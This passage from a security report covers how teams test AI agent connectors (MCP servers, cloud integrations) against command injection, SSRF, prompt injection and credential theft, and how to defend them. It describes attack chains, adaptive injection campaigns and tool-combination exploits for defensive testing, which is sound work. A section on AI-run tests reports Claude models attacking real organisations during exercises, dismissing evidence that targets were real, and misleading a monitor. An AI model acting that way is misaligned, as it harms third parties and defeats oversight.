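Salesloft later said its investigation found that the attackers first entered its GitHub account, then reached Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. They got into the cloud before they had the integration's credentials, the reverse of the order in the connector cases. No customer had to make a mistake, and the requests to Salesforce carried valid tokens. A company that connects an AI agent to its systems through an outside provider takes the same risk, because the provider may store tokens for hundreds of other customers in the same place.

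### Whether an attacker has completed the full route

As of early December 2026, no publicly confirmed attack had used a connector flaw to take over a cloud tenant. The May attack through Langflow came closest, because the stolen keys worked in AWS. But it started with a flaw in an agent platform rather than a connector, and there is no sign that the attacker gained control of the AWS account. The Drift attackers stole data from hundreds of organisations without exploiting a connector flaw. Public reports on November's attacks on Azure API Management don't describe an attacker taking control of a tenant.

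Attackers have completed the second half of the route, from credentials to cloud takeover, without starting from a connector. Sysdig describes an intruder who found AWS credentials in public storage buckets, gained wider permissions by changing the code of an existing cloud function, and then used 19 AWS identities. The same attack could have started with credentials taken from a connector, since AWS doesn't check how someone obtained a key.

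The lack of a confirmed case may partly reflect how researchers collect evidence. A decoy normally holds no key to a real company's cloud, so an attacker who breaks into the decoy can't use it to take over a tenant. Companies that lose control of a tenant may not publish how it happened, or may lack the logs to find out. Many of the attackers described here could also make money from computing power or API keys without controlling a tenant.

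## How security teams test a connector

A company can test whether a particular attack works on a particular connector, but it can't judge from published flaw rates whether its own connectors are safe. It makes sense to start with the steps that take the least effort. The team finds out which connectors the company has and what they can do, reads their code, attacks a copy directly, and finally tests with the model included.

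The team should test only systems it owns or has permission to test. Connectors complicate this because they call other companies' services. For example, a company may own a logic app, but Microsoft runs the gateway behind it, and Microsoft's rules for researchers determine what a tester may try there. Before starting, the team should write down which accounts, hosts and addresses it may touch, and what result would be enough proof of a flaw to stop testing.

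### Listing connectors and their identities

Local servers appear in the settings files of editors and agent applications, next to the commands that start them. A scan of the company's network finds remote servers. The cloud account's list of identities can reveal forgotten connectors, because something must be using any identity with recent activity. Low-code connections need a separate search, since Azure often creates them automatically.

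For each connector, the team records the version, the address, the login callers need, the identity the connector uses, and that identity's roles. The team should get the version from the running copy, because an old container can still have a flaw long after the project has fixed it.

### Mapping what each tool can do

The team then asks each connector for its list of tools and notes the worst each tool could do. A tool might start a program, read or write a file, send a network request, change a cloud resource, or store text that a model will read later. A tool described as saving reports may be able to write a file anywhere on the host unless its code prevents this.

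When a vendor doesn't share the source code, the tool descriptions are the best place to start. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) uses them to guess how data moves through an MCP server and to write attack scenarios that a tester can try after getting access. The scenarios are guesses until tested, because a description rarely explains what the code does with an argument.

Some tools are dangerous only in combination. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool rejects dangerous commands, but it checks only the text of the command, so an attacker can use the first tool to save a forbidden operation in a script and then use the second to run the script.

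Zha and colleagues wrote SCAN-MCP, a program that looks for such combinations. It reported 20 combinations in a sample of 100 servers, and the researchers reproduced 19 of them in isolated virtual machines. None of the 19 attacks worked when they ran only the last tool in the combination, so a team that tests tools one at a time would probably have missed them all. But the 19 came from only nine servers, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

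A server with 20 tools has 380 ordered pairs of tools, and the Azure MCP Server, with 276 tools, has 75,900, which is too many to test by hand. It is more practical to start with pairs where one tool writes something the other reads, such as a file, a setting or a database record.

### Tracing arguments through the source code

If the source code is available, the team traces each argument from the tool to the code that uses it. The functions that matter most are those that start other programs, write files or send network requests. Token Security describes how Simon noticed the Azure CLI tool in the Azure MCP Server's list of tools, then searched the source code for process launches to see how the tool worked. For each argument, the tester checks whether anything validates it along the way, and whether the validation still applies after a redirect or a change of file path.

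Programs can do much of this tracing. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, ran one on 39,884 public repositories of MCP servers. It works as follows:

1. The program searches the code for paths from a tool's arguments to dangerous functions. It knows 93 such functions in JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 in Python, and it drops paths that include a safety check it recognises.
2. It works out which tool each path belongs to, because the first search identifies only the file.
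3. It starts the server and records every call to the dangerous functions. A language model writes four differently worded requests, each meant to make an agent call the tool with a hostile argument.
4. It scores whether the agent chose the right tool and how far the argument got. If the agent chose the wrong tool, the program changes the wording of the request. If the tool was right but the argument didn't reach the dangerous function, the program changes the argument.
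5. It repeats this until the attack works or it runs out of rounds.

The program VIPER-MCP found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers by the time Sun and colleagues published. They counted a flaw only after an attack had produced a visible effect. In a sample of 500 servers, the program took about 15 minutes per server.

Researchers measured VIPER-MCP's error rate on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of the relevant flaws. It raised no false alarms and missed 10 of the flawed servers (7.7%). A Cisco scanner that relies on tool descriptions raised 32 false alarms and missed 95. MCPSafetyScanner, which probes running servers without guidance from their code, raised 56 and missed 83.

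The 7.7% miss rate is probably too low. VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 flawed servers, which is why those 67 were in the test. Sun and colleagues explain that the program missed ten servers because it doesn't look for their types of flaw, so all ten must be among the other 63. Its miss rate on flaws discovered by other people is therefore about 16%.

The program also looks for only three types of flaw: command injection, SSRF and path traversal. It doesn't check for a missing login, and it can't read C#, the language of the Azure MCP Server, so it wouldn't have found the flaw behind Simon's attack. A clean result can save a team some reading, but the team still needs the other tests.

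A scan can also find no flaws because its model refused the task. In tests by Sun and colleagues, VIPER-MCP succeeded on at most 2 of the 130 flawed servers when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored the attacks, and on 83 to 88 when GPT-5.4-mini did. A team should therefore run its scanner on a server with a known flaw before trusting a scan that finds none.

Testers need to separate proven findings from unproven ones. Zha and colleagues use three levels. A candidate is a plausible path in the code, a reported finding adds a proposed attack with a predicted effect, and a confirmed finding is one that a person has reproduced. They confirmed 124 of the 150 findings that SCAN-MCP reported in their sample. Some of the others failed confirmation only because the testers lacked a login or storage service that the server needed, so an unconfirmed finding may still be real.

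SCAN-MCP's filters also discarded 44 real flaws. Without them, the program reported 519 findings instead of 150, and the researchers confirmed 168 instead of 124. Reviewing the extra 369 findings may not be worthwhile for a company with thousands of connectors, but it is for a single connector with broad rights over the company's cloud.

### Calling the connector directly

Padilla points out that a deployed server's access controls and settings may differ from those in its source code. The team therefore next calls a running copy of the server without a model. To avoid risking real data, the team can use a test identity on a separate copy with the same version and settings.

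Testing with direct calls is also more reliable than testing through a model, which is why Simon used them. Sun and colleagues found that agents often changed hostile arguments before sending them, for example by making quotation marks harmless. One attack needed eight rounds of rewording to take full effect, so a tester who stopped after the first would have recorded a vulnerable server as safe.

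The tester first requests the list of tools and calls each one without logging in, because a server may protect one kind of request but not the other. Next, the tester logs in as a user with few permissions and requests something that only other users may see. Finally, the tester logs in as a permitted user and sends hostile arguments based on the code tracing.

If the connector rejects a call, its own check worked. But if Azure returns the "forbidden" error, the connector passed the request on and only the identity's roles prevented harm, so the same call could succeed as soon as an administrator adds a role.

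### Proving a flaw without causing damage

A tester has to show that an attack works without doing what a real attacker would do. Simon's harmless test script is one example, but other flaws need different proof:

| Proof | Flaw it suits | What success shows | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker file with a random name | Running code or writing files | The connector ran the command or wrote the file | Choose an unused location and delete the file afterwards |
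| Listener, a web server that the team controls | SSRF | The connector sent a request, and any token it attached | Use a test identity, in case the request contains its token |
| Stand-in metadata service | SSRF aimed at credentials | The connector can fetch a token and return it to the caller | Apply the same header rules as the real service |
| Decoy credentials that raise an alarm when used | Theft of secrets | A thief could read them, and the company would notice their use | Give them no permissions |
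| Two tenants belonging to the team | Access to another customer's data | A request from one tenant reached the other | Check the provider's testing rules first |

The stand-in metadata service runs on an isolated network, at the address where the connector would expect the real one, and returns a fake token. If that token comes back to the tester, it is much clearer evidence than Padilla's timing measurement.

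A request to the listener from the connector's own IP address is good evidence of SSRF. A DNS lookup alone is weaker evidence, because a security product that inspects links could have looked up the listener's name. Using a different name for each test at least shows which test triggered the lookup.

For a cross-customer test, the team puts a random phrase in the second tenant and tries to retrieve it from the first. If the phrase comes back, the team stops, because trying the same request on a real customer would add no useful evidence and would be an attack.

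Before each test, the team should decide what counts as success and restore the system to the same clean state. Otherwise a marker file left over from one test could make the next one look successful.

### Testing whether hostile text causes the same call

After calling the connector directly to see what it would do with a hostile argument, the team tests whether an outsider could make the model send that argument. Testers place instructions wherever outsiders can write, such as support tickets, shared documents and web pages, then give the agent an ordinary task that involves reading them.

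A tool's own description can also contain malicious instructions. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how to test for this. The tester connects the agent's application to a local server with a hostile tool, asks for something simple, such as adding two numbers, and checks whether the application warns the user, asks for confirmation, blocks the call or logs it. The result is "safe", "partial" or "unsafe", where "partial" means that the attack ran but with warnings or limits. If the connector has cloud credentials, a partial result should normally count as a failure, because an attack that runs with only a warning could still delete a database.

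The choice of injected instruction affects the test result. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested models for Google DeepMind with harmless instructions unrelated to the user's task. In one example, an agent was booking a tutoring session when the injected text told it to record someone's vital signs. A model may refuse to delete files because it recognises the harm, yet still obey a harmless instruction in the same document. An attacker could then combine several harmless steps to cause damage, so it is worth testing both harmful and harmless instructions.

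Asking a model whether a page contains an attack cannot replace testing whether the model follows the attack while carrying out a task. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some models recognised injected instructions when asked to look for them, but followed the same instructions during a task.

### How many attempts are enough

A connector's code normally handles the same argument the same way each time, so testers can learn from a single rejection. Because a model's response can vary, they have to repeat an attempt against it and interpret how often it succeeds.

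Suppose a model resists 100 attempts. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability that all 100 fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3%. The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

When no attempt succeeds, the team can approximate the upper limit on the attack's success rate by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. To bring the limit down to 1%, the team needs about 300 attempts without a success, and for 0.1% it needs about 3,000. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that two fixed attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet never succeeded in 144 test cases, and gives an upper limit of 2.60%. This is higher than the 2.1% from dividing 3 by 144 because the paper uses a slightly more cautious type of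 interval.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Sending the same ticket to the same model 100 times reveals little about other tickets. A better sample varies the wording, the user's task and where the text appears.

Testing with a fixed set of attack texts doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by learning from failure. Chen and colleagues tested this with a program that ran an agent in a sandbox, worked out why an attack had failed, rewrote the text and tried again. They defined success beforehand and reset the sandbox before every attempt. The original texts, most of them found on real websites, succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. With up to 64 attempts per task, success rates rose to 30.66% to 95.41%.

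Part of that increase could come from repeated attempts alone. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, at least one of 64 would succeed 93% of the time. Repeating the same text on the same task usually gives similar results, so rewriting the text probably helped a lot, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The distinction matters little to a defender, because a real attacker can both retry and rewrite.

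Kurakin and colleagues used a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that shared notes and their best attempts. Some recent models had resisted more than 99% of attacks written by people in a public competition, but the strongest versions of this group succeeded against even the most robust models tested. The researchers had turned off the Gemini models' external protections, so the results apply to the models rather than to finished products. In their tests, every model's resistance fell as the attacker became more capable, so a good result may not hold against later attackers.

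A series of adaptive attempts should count as one trial with a fixed budget, as it does in *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents. Suppose a team runs 20 separate campaigns of up to 50 attempts each and none succeeds. It has 20 trials rather than 1,000, so the upper limit on the success rate is about 14% per campaign instead of 0.3% per attempt. That limit applies only to attackers about as capable as the one in the test.

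### What a thief could do with the identity

A connector may pass every earlier test and still have an undiscovered flaw, so the team should also work out what an attacker could do with the connector's stolen credentials. It can begin by comparing the roles assigned to the connector's identity with the operations that the tools need. If the tools only list storage accounts but the identity can delete virtual machines, the identity has a permission that the connector doesn't need and an attacker could use.

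The comparison has to include everything the identity can reach indirectly, for example by reading a stored password or calling another agent with a broader role. The team can check its conclusions by giving a test identity the same roles and trying one harmless operation of each kind, such as reading a marker secret. This test can reveal permissions inherited from a group or a wider part of the account, which a quick look at the identity's own roles may miss.

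Mitigant, which sells simulated attacks on cloud accounts, has built one based on the AgentCore escalation described by Unit 42. Its program creates two temporary agents, an attacker and a victim, and gives the attacker the broad role from the AgentCore starter toolkit. The attacker repeats Unit 42's steps and leaves a false instruction in the victim's memory. It also looks for Code Interpreters with wider permissions and sends requests directly to the victim. The program deletes everything at the end. The exercise takes about four minutes, including less than a minute for the attack.

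The victim's memory contained customer conversations and what Mitigant calls production credentials. Both were presumably invented, since the program had just created the victim. The program also supplies the broad role, so a successful rehearsal doesn't show that the company's own agents have such a role. The rehearsal is more useful for finding out whether the security team would notice the attack.

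This kind of test is safest in a separate AWS account. Mitigant says its program does not touch existing agents, but the role it gives the attacker has access to every agent in the account, so a mistake in the script could affect real conversations.

### Checking that the logs record each step

Mitigant found much the same gaps in AWS's audit log as BeyondTrust did. Even with the optional logging turned on, AWS hid the text that the attacker had added to the victim's memory. An investigator could prove that someone had changed the memory but would have to inspect it directly to learn what the instruction was.

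A security team can test whether its logs are adequate by asking a colleague who didn't run the tests to work out from them what happened. For every step, the colleague should be able to name the caller, the tool, the arguments, the identity the connector used and the resulting cloud operation. The connector's log and the cloud's log often have no identifier in common. The colleague then has to match entries by time, which may be impossible on a busy connector with one shared identity.

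The connector's logs shouldn't contain the test's decoy credentials. A connector that records full arguments and responses may copy secrets into a system that many more employees can read.

### Looking for the same mistake elsewhere

After a fix, the team should repeat the original test, try variations on it, and test other functions that take the same kind of input. Security researchers call this search for related flaws variant hunting. Microsoft's first fix to Azure API Connections covered one function but left a similar one vulnerable.

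Microsoft's *INTERN(al) MSRC variant hunting* describes how Brian McNulty, who joined the company's security response centre as an intern in May 2025, found more than 22 critical flaws in two months. In one common mistake, applications accepted sign-ins from any Entra tenant instead of only Microsoft's own. McNulty and a colleague, Luis Plascencia, built a tool called IMPOSTR to find other applications with this flaw. It added each application to an "imposter tenant" outside Microsoft, tried to sign in from there, and flagged successful sign-ins for a person to review.

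McNulty found about 6,000 such applications, but almost all of them ran a second check after sign-in and showed outsiders nothing. A team that skipped the review and counted every successful sign-in as a flaw would have reported thousands of false alarms.

One of the flagged applications passed this second check but still had a flaw in a Copilot chat its developers had added. The chat ran on a different domain and used its own token. The function that issued the token required no login or permission, so the chat bypassed the protection on the rest of the application. This is a good reason to repeat access tests whenever a product gains an AI feature, even if the older parts haven't changed.

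McNulty then asked the same questions about MCP. A server belonging to Microsoft Word's engineers didn't check callers' permissions, so an attacker with a valid session identifier could read some production logs. He also found flaws in the sample MCP servers that Microsoft publishes for developers to copy. An employee who clicked a malicious link could unknowingly let an attacker's program access the server in the employee's name.

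A flaw in a template is harder to remove than a flaw in a single server, because correcting the template doesn't change the servers already copied from it. The company has to search its own code for those servers, which is much faster with an inventory that records where each connector's code came from.

### When AI agents run the tests

An AI agent can run many of these tests faster than a person, but it can also attack the wrong system. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises had noticed.

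In one exercise, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the invented company, so it attacked the real website and took credentials and customer data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described them as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, Anthropic had changed its view and concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. But it also believed that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended.

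Both explanations call for testing the isolation itself. Before each run, a person or a simple script should try to reach the internet from the exact environment the agent will use. The check should cover ordinary web requests, name lookups, software repositories and any proxy, because each may take a different route. It should also cover the real metadata service and the company's internal network. If any attempt succeeds, the run doesn't start.

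If the agent's model runs on an outside service, the test network must allow traffic to that service but can block everything else. The allowed traffic should preferably go through a gateway that the agent can't control. Made-up targets should use domain names reserved for testing, which nobody can register.

The instructions should still list the systems the agent may attack. None of the prompts in the four incidents did this, and Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have helped. Such limits can't replace isolation, though, because a model may ignore or misread them. Isolation also isn't possible in every test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions.

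Someone also has to watch the run as it happens. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the break-ins before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident. Anthropic later tried new monitors that read the models' reasoning after a run, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. An alarm on traffic to any unexpected destination is a useful second check because network records don't depend on the model's reasoning.

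### A test plan for an invented connector

Suppose a company has built a connector called DeskQuery for its support staff. Customers write tickets, and an AI agent reads them, looks up the affected cloud resources and drafts replies. DeskQuery has three tools. `read_ticket` opens a ticket and downloads its attachments, `run_query` looks up resources in Azure, and `save_report` writes a file to a reports folder. Two subsidiaries share one installation. Each has its own tenant, where DeskQuery's identity is allowed to read one resource group.

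The team builds a copy of DeskQuery with two test tenants and invented data. If an AI agent will run any of the tests, the team first confirms that the agent can't reach anything outside this copy.

| Test | What the team does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Compares running copies of DeskQuery with the company's records | The records show every copy's version, owner, identity and roles |
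| 2. No login | Requests the tool list and calls each tool without credentials | DeskQuery refuses every request and sends nothing to Azure |
| 3. Wrong employee | Repeats the calls as an employee outside the support team | DeskQuery refuses every request and sends nothing to Azure |
| 4. Query limits | Asks `run_query` to read another resource group and to change a resource | DeskQuery refuses both requests before they reach Azure |
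| 5. Attachments | Gives `read_ticket` the address of a stand-in metadata service, directly, through a redirect and through a name that changes its IP address | The stand-in receives no request |
| 6. File writes | Asks `save_report` to write a marker file outside the reports folder | No marker file appears outside the folder |
| 7. Combinations | Saves a harmless file, then checks whether another tool treats it as a setting, query or program | No tool does so |
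| 8. Hostile ticket, forbidden call | Runs 20 adaptive campaigns in which a ticket asks the model for the calls in tests 4 to 6 | None of the calls has the forbidden effect, even if the model sends it |
| 9. Hostile ticket, permitted call | Runs 60 adaptive campaigns in which a ticket asks the model to look up a decoy resource and put its name in the reply | The name appears in no reply |
| 10. Stolen identity | Uses a test identity with the same roles from another machine | It can read one resource group and do nothing else, and its use raises an alarm |
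| 11. Two tenants | Signs in as a user of one test tenant and requests a marked resource in the other | The marker never comes back |
| 12. Logs | Asks a colleague to reconstruct tests 2 to 11 from the logs | The colleague can identify the caller, tool, arguments and identity for every call |
| 13. Repairs | Repeats each failed test after the repair, with variations and on similar functions | Every repeated test passes |

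Tests 8 and 9 have different pass conditions because DeskQuery has more control over the result of test 8. It can refuse a forbidden call whatever the model has read, so test 8 can pass even if the model follows the ticket's instructions. The team should still record how often the model does so. Test 9 uses a query that support staff make every day, and DeskQuery can't tell that a customer's ticket prompted it, so the result depends largely on the model.

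If all 60 campaigns in test 9 fail, the true success rate could still be about 5% per campaign. The company should decide before the test whether it could accept that rate for the data in the resource group. If it couldn't, it would have to change what the agent can read or send, because running more campaigns would make the estimate more precise without making the model safer.

If `read_ticket` rejects the stand-in's address when the tester supplies it directly but follows a redirect to it, the tool fails Test 5. It fails even if the stand-in returns no token because the request lacks the required header, since the same technique could reach an internal system that doesn't require one. Once the developers make the tool check every redirect, the attack stops working.

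For test 13, the tester looks for other code in DeskQuery that downloads something. `read_ticket` also loads pictures embedded in a ticket's text, using a different function that the developers didn't fix. A picture address with the same redirect reaches the stand-in. This time the developers move the check into one function that handles all downloads. The tester repeats test 5 for attachments and pictures. Because a customer can put either in a ticket, the tester then repeats the affected part of test 8.

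## Which controls stop the escalation

An attack on a connector needs all five conditions in the chain, so a defender can stop it by removing any one of them. Each control below would have helped in only some of the cases. No customer could have fixed the Azure API Connections flaws, because they were inside Microsoft's own service.

| Control | Case it would have stopped or limited | How it fails |
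|---|---|---|
| Login for callers | MCPwned | The attacker has a valid account, or plants text for the model to read |
| On-behalf-of access | CVE-2026-26118, where a caller could gain the server's rights | The attacker steers an administrator's agent or runs code on the host |
| Narrow connector identity | AgentCorruption and "Agent God Mode" | The provider fails to keep agents apart, as in Dialogflow CX |
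| Specific tools instead of a command line | MCPwned | A specific tool doesn't check an argument, or two tools are dangerous together |
| Isolated execution | LiteLLM and other command fields | The isolated environment has credentials of its own |
| Limits on outgoing traffic, hardened metadata service | JPMorgan's documentation server, CVE-2026-26118 | The attacker uses a permitted address, or runs code that meets the metadata service's rules |
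| Human approval | Windsurf | The user approves without understanding, or the attacker's script answers |
| Gateway that inspects calls | MCPwned | The attacker sends a harmful argument to a permitted tool, or goes around the gateway |

### A login for every caller

Requiring a login would have stopped Simon's attack on the Azure MCP Server at the first request, but it does little against people who already have legitimate access. The attacker in the API Connections case was an ordinary Azure customer, and the public chatbot in AgentCorruption was meant to be open to anyone. LiteLLM required a valid API key but didn't check whether the key's owner was allowed to start programs.

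MCP had no authorisation rules at first. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces how they developed:

| Revision | Main change to authorisation |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | None, so developers chose their own method |
| 26 March 2025 | A first set of rules, based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | Clients must name the server a token is for, which stops a malicious server from obtaining tokens meant for other services |
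| 25 November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves through a document at a web address they control |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check which login service sent an answer, if the answer names one |

The November 2025 revision also let servers request additional permissions when a task needs them, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025). A client can therefore start with a token that grants very few permissions.

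The first rules, from Model Context Protocol (2025), made authorisation optional, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still does. A server that lets anyone call its tools therefore complies with the standard. A server that implements the rules must check a token on every request, confirm that the token was meant for that server, and reject all others. The rules only recommend short-lived tokens and narrow permissions. Local stdio servers, which the rules don't cover, should take credentials from the environment.

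These rules cover the caller's login to the connector. They don't require the connector to use the caller's permissions in the cloud, so a compliant connector can still use one powerful identity for every caller.

The check added in July 2026 addresses mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who runs one login service tricks a client into sending it a login code from an honest service. The client now compares the name in the response with the service it contacted. But including the name is recommended ("SHOULD"), not required, and the client can continue without it if the service never advertised that it would include it. The same revision also stops clients from reusing their registered credentials with a different login service, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog.

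Older servers stay exposed because a new revision doesn't change software already running, and operators have little reason to adopt an optional rule quickly. The protocol also retires old features slowly. SSE, the transport used by the servers Simon attacked, has been deprecated since March 2025, but the July revision keeps it for at least another year.

Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers in May, of which 40.55% (about 3,200) offered tools without a login. Some of these, such as Microsoft's connector for its public documentation, are probably open on purpose.

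### The end of sessions

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July revision "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers". Much of this criticism concerns the removal of sessions. Previously, a server could use a session identifier to remember a client between requests. Now the model must send back a handle, such as the number of an unfinished order, with each later call. Kale warns that an attacker could obtain a handle through a prompt injection in a support ticket, then use it as a credential.

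The maintainers removed sessions mainly to make large services easier to run. According to Model Context Protocol, a session tied each client to one copy of a server, and operators often needed a shared store of session data. Without sessions, any copy can answer any request. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers also say that handles work better than hidden session data because the model can see them and pass them between tools.

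That visibility also creates Kale's risk, but a stolen handle is useful only if the server doesn't check who is presenting it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends storing each handle with the user's verified identity and rejecting it when anyone else presents it. An outsider who copied an employee's handle then couldn't use it. The check doesn't help if planted text makes the employee's own agent use the handle, and it is impossible on a server without a login.

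Kale is therefore right that developers have to do this work and that careless developers can leave users exposed. But the duty is not entirely new, because developers already had to protect session identifiers from theft. The title of Kale's article overstates the danger for servers that follow the recommendation.

### Exchanging the caller's token

On-behalf-of access depends on each token having an audience, which is the one service that should accept it. When an employee uses a connector for Azure, the exchange works as follows:

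1. The employee signs in at Entra ID, which issues a token with the employee as the user and the connector as the audience.
2. The agent sends this token to the connector, which checks the audience. Azure's management interface would reject the same token, because it is a different service.
3. The connector sends the token to Entra ID, proves its own identity, and names the service it wants to call.
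4. Entra ID checks that the connector may act for users at that service. It then issues a second token for the same employee, with Azure as the audience.
5. The connector calls Azure with the second token, and Azure applies the employee's permissions.

The proof in step 3 prevents a thief who has only the first token from exchanging it. But an attacker who runs code on the connector's host can probably use the connector's proof too, and could then exchange every token that arrives.

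Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids servers to forward a caller's token and requires a separate one for the next service. If a connector skipped the exchange and forwarded the caller's token to Azure, the client would have to request a token issued for Azure and hand it to the connector. A malicious or compromised connector could then use that token at Azure directly, for operations that none of its tools offer.

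Failing to check a token's audience is also dangerous. Suppose the employee uses a lunch-ordering connector run by an outside company. If the Azure connector accepted any valid token for that employee, the lunch company could use the token it had received to act as the employee in Azure. The logs would misleadingly attribute the request to the employee.

### Agents that run with no user present

An agent that looks for unused storage every night has no signed-in user, so there is no user token to exchange. It is better to give the agent its own identity, with only the permissions the job requires, than to store an employee's login for it. With an employee's login, the agent would have all of that employee's permissions and might stop working when the employee left.

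If a nightly agent deletes unused storage accounts under its own connector identity, the identity may again have more permissions than the person who influences it. Anyone who can write text that the agent reads may be able to steer it, and nobody is watching while it runs. The company can limit the damage by separating the search from the deletion. The agent's identity can only list storage accounts and write a report, and an employee deletes the unused ones the next morning using their own permissions.

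The agent should also stop when it lacks a permission. Under MCP's rules, a client acting for a user should request the additional permission, but one acting for itself may stop instead. Stopping is usually safer for an unattended job.

### The agent identities AWS previewed

At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS previewed a feature that gives each agent its own identity. In *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, 林 (2026) explains that companies often let several programs share one role, so a break-in at one program puts everything the role can reach at risk. The new feature uses SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs. AWS issues a short-lived credential if the program's environment matches a template.

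The credential can be a signed web token, which lasts up to an hour, or a certificate, which lasts 12 hours by default but which an administrator can shorten to as little as one hour. The preview is free and works with AgentCore's Runtime and Gateway and Amazon's Kubernetes service.

Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen credential works, but the attacker who broke into a Langflow server in May took only 12 minutes to start using a stolen AWS key.

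It is still unclear how the new identities will work with companies' existing roles. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, published on 2 December, raises this question, and 林's later report doesn't settle it. KBY Technologies argues that an agent with a broad role has broad access whatever its identity is called. AgentCorruption supports this view, because the harm came from what the default role allowed. If AWS replaces broad roles by default, the feature could prevent such attacks. If AWS only labels those roles, investigators could trace an attack more easily, but the attacker could still do just as much.

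Neither report gives a general release date or says whether a stolen credential would work on another machine. The relationship to AgentCore Identity is also unclear. AWS already offers that service to manage agents' credentials and their access on behalf of users.

### Permissions that still apply after a theft

AWS advises companies to assume that an agent could use every permission it has, and to grant permissions based on how much damage they would accept. In AgentCorruption, following this advice would have limited the role to the agent's own memory and image.

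On AWS, an agent can also narrow its permissions for a single tool call. It requests temporary credentials with a session policy that limits what they can do, and AWS allows only actions that both the role and the policy permit. If the role can read and delete files in ten storage buckets and the session policy allows only reading from one, the tool can only read from that bucket.

A session policy protects well against a model that makes a bad request, but much less against an attacker who runs code on the machine. The agent's code chooses the session policy, so an attacker with the agent's credentials could request new ones without that policy. A permission boundary is stronger here. The security team attaches it to the role, and it limits the role's permissions no matter what the agent requests, provided the attacker can't change the boundary.

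### Specific tools and ways around them

Removing the Azure CLI tool mattered because a tool that can only list storage accounts can't download a script. Tools this limited still need to check their arguments, as CVE-2026-26118 shows.

A company can also undo this protection by giving the agent a shell alongside its connectors. AWS warns that coding assistants can use a shell to call its services without going through an MCP server. The MCP servers that AWS runs add a label to every call they make, and callers can't forge it. An administrator can write a rule that blocks labelled calls from deleting anything. If the agent uses the shell, its calls have no label, so the rule doesn't apply.

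Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, proposes a partial remedy for agents on engineers' laptops. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex set environment variables that identify the current session. The company's login service would add this information to the credentials, so that AWS's audit log could distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's. This is useful for investigating mistakes, but if the agent or an attacker removed the variables, the agent's actions could look like the engineer's.

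### Isolation and outgoing traffic

An attacker who entered a command in LiteLLM's settings would have had little to steal if the command had run in a container with no keys and no route to the metadata service. Running code on a separate machine is not enough if that machine holds credentials, as AgentCore's microVMs did.

Limits on outgoing traffic can make up for mistakes in a connector's address checks. *Security Best Practices* recommends an egress proxy, a program that handles outgoing requests and blocks those to internal addresses. Such a proxy could have protected internal systems from JPMorgan's unchecked tool. A proxy that allowed only Azure's management addresses would have blocked the request to the attacker's server in CVE-2026-26118.

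The list of permitted destinations has to be precise. In Simon's attack, the script came from the attacker's own Azure storage account, so a rule permitting all Azure storage would have allowed the download. The network must also block every route that bypasses the proxy, because an attacker who can run code doesn't have to use it.

Even a hardened metadata service gives credentials to code that can make the full request, so companies can also limit where stolen credentials work. AWS recommends "data perimeters", rules that allow requests only from expected networks. These rules could have stopped Zenity's researchers from continuing the attack on their own computer, but not from sending the same requests from inside the microVM. Microsoft gives similar advice for Key Vault, which companies can make unreachable from the public internet.

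### Human approval

Approval works best when the person sees exactly what will happen. Windsurf started a new local server without asking. *Security Best Practices* requires applications with one-click server installation to show the complete command and wait for consent, but a user may still not understand the command. An agent can also make thousands of calls in seconds, according to AWS, and nobody can review that many. Companies should therefore require approval only for a few operations, such as deleting data or changing permissions.

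Since the July revision, a server asks for confirmation by answering the call with a question, and the client repeats the call with the user's reply attached. A script can still supply that reply, so approval is harder to fake if the user has to sign in to a separate web page to give it. MCP has allowed servers to send users to such a page since November 2025.

### A gateway in front of the servers

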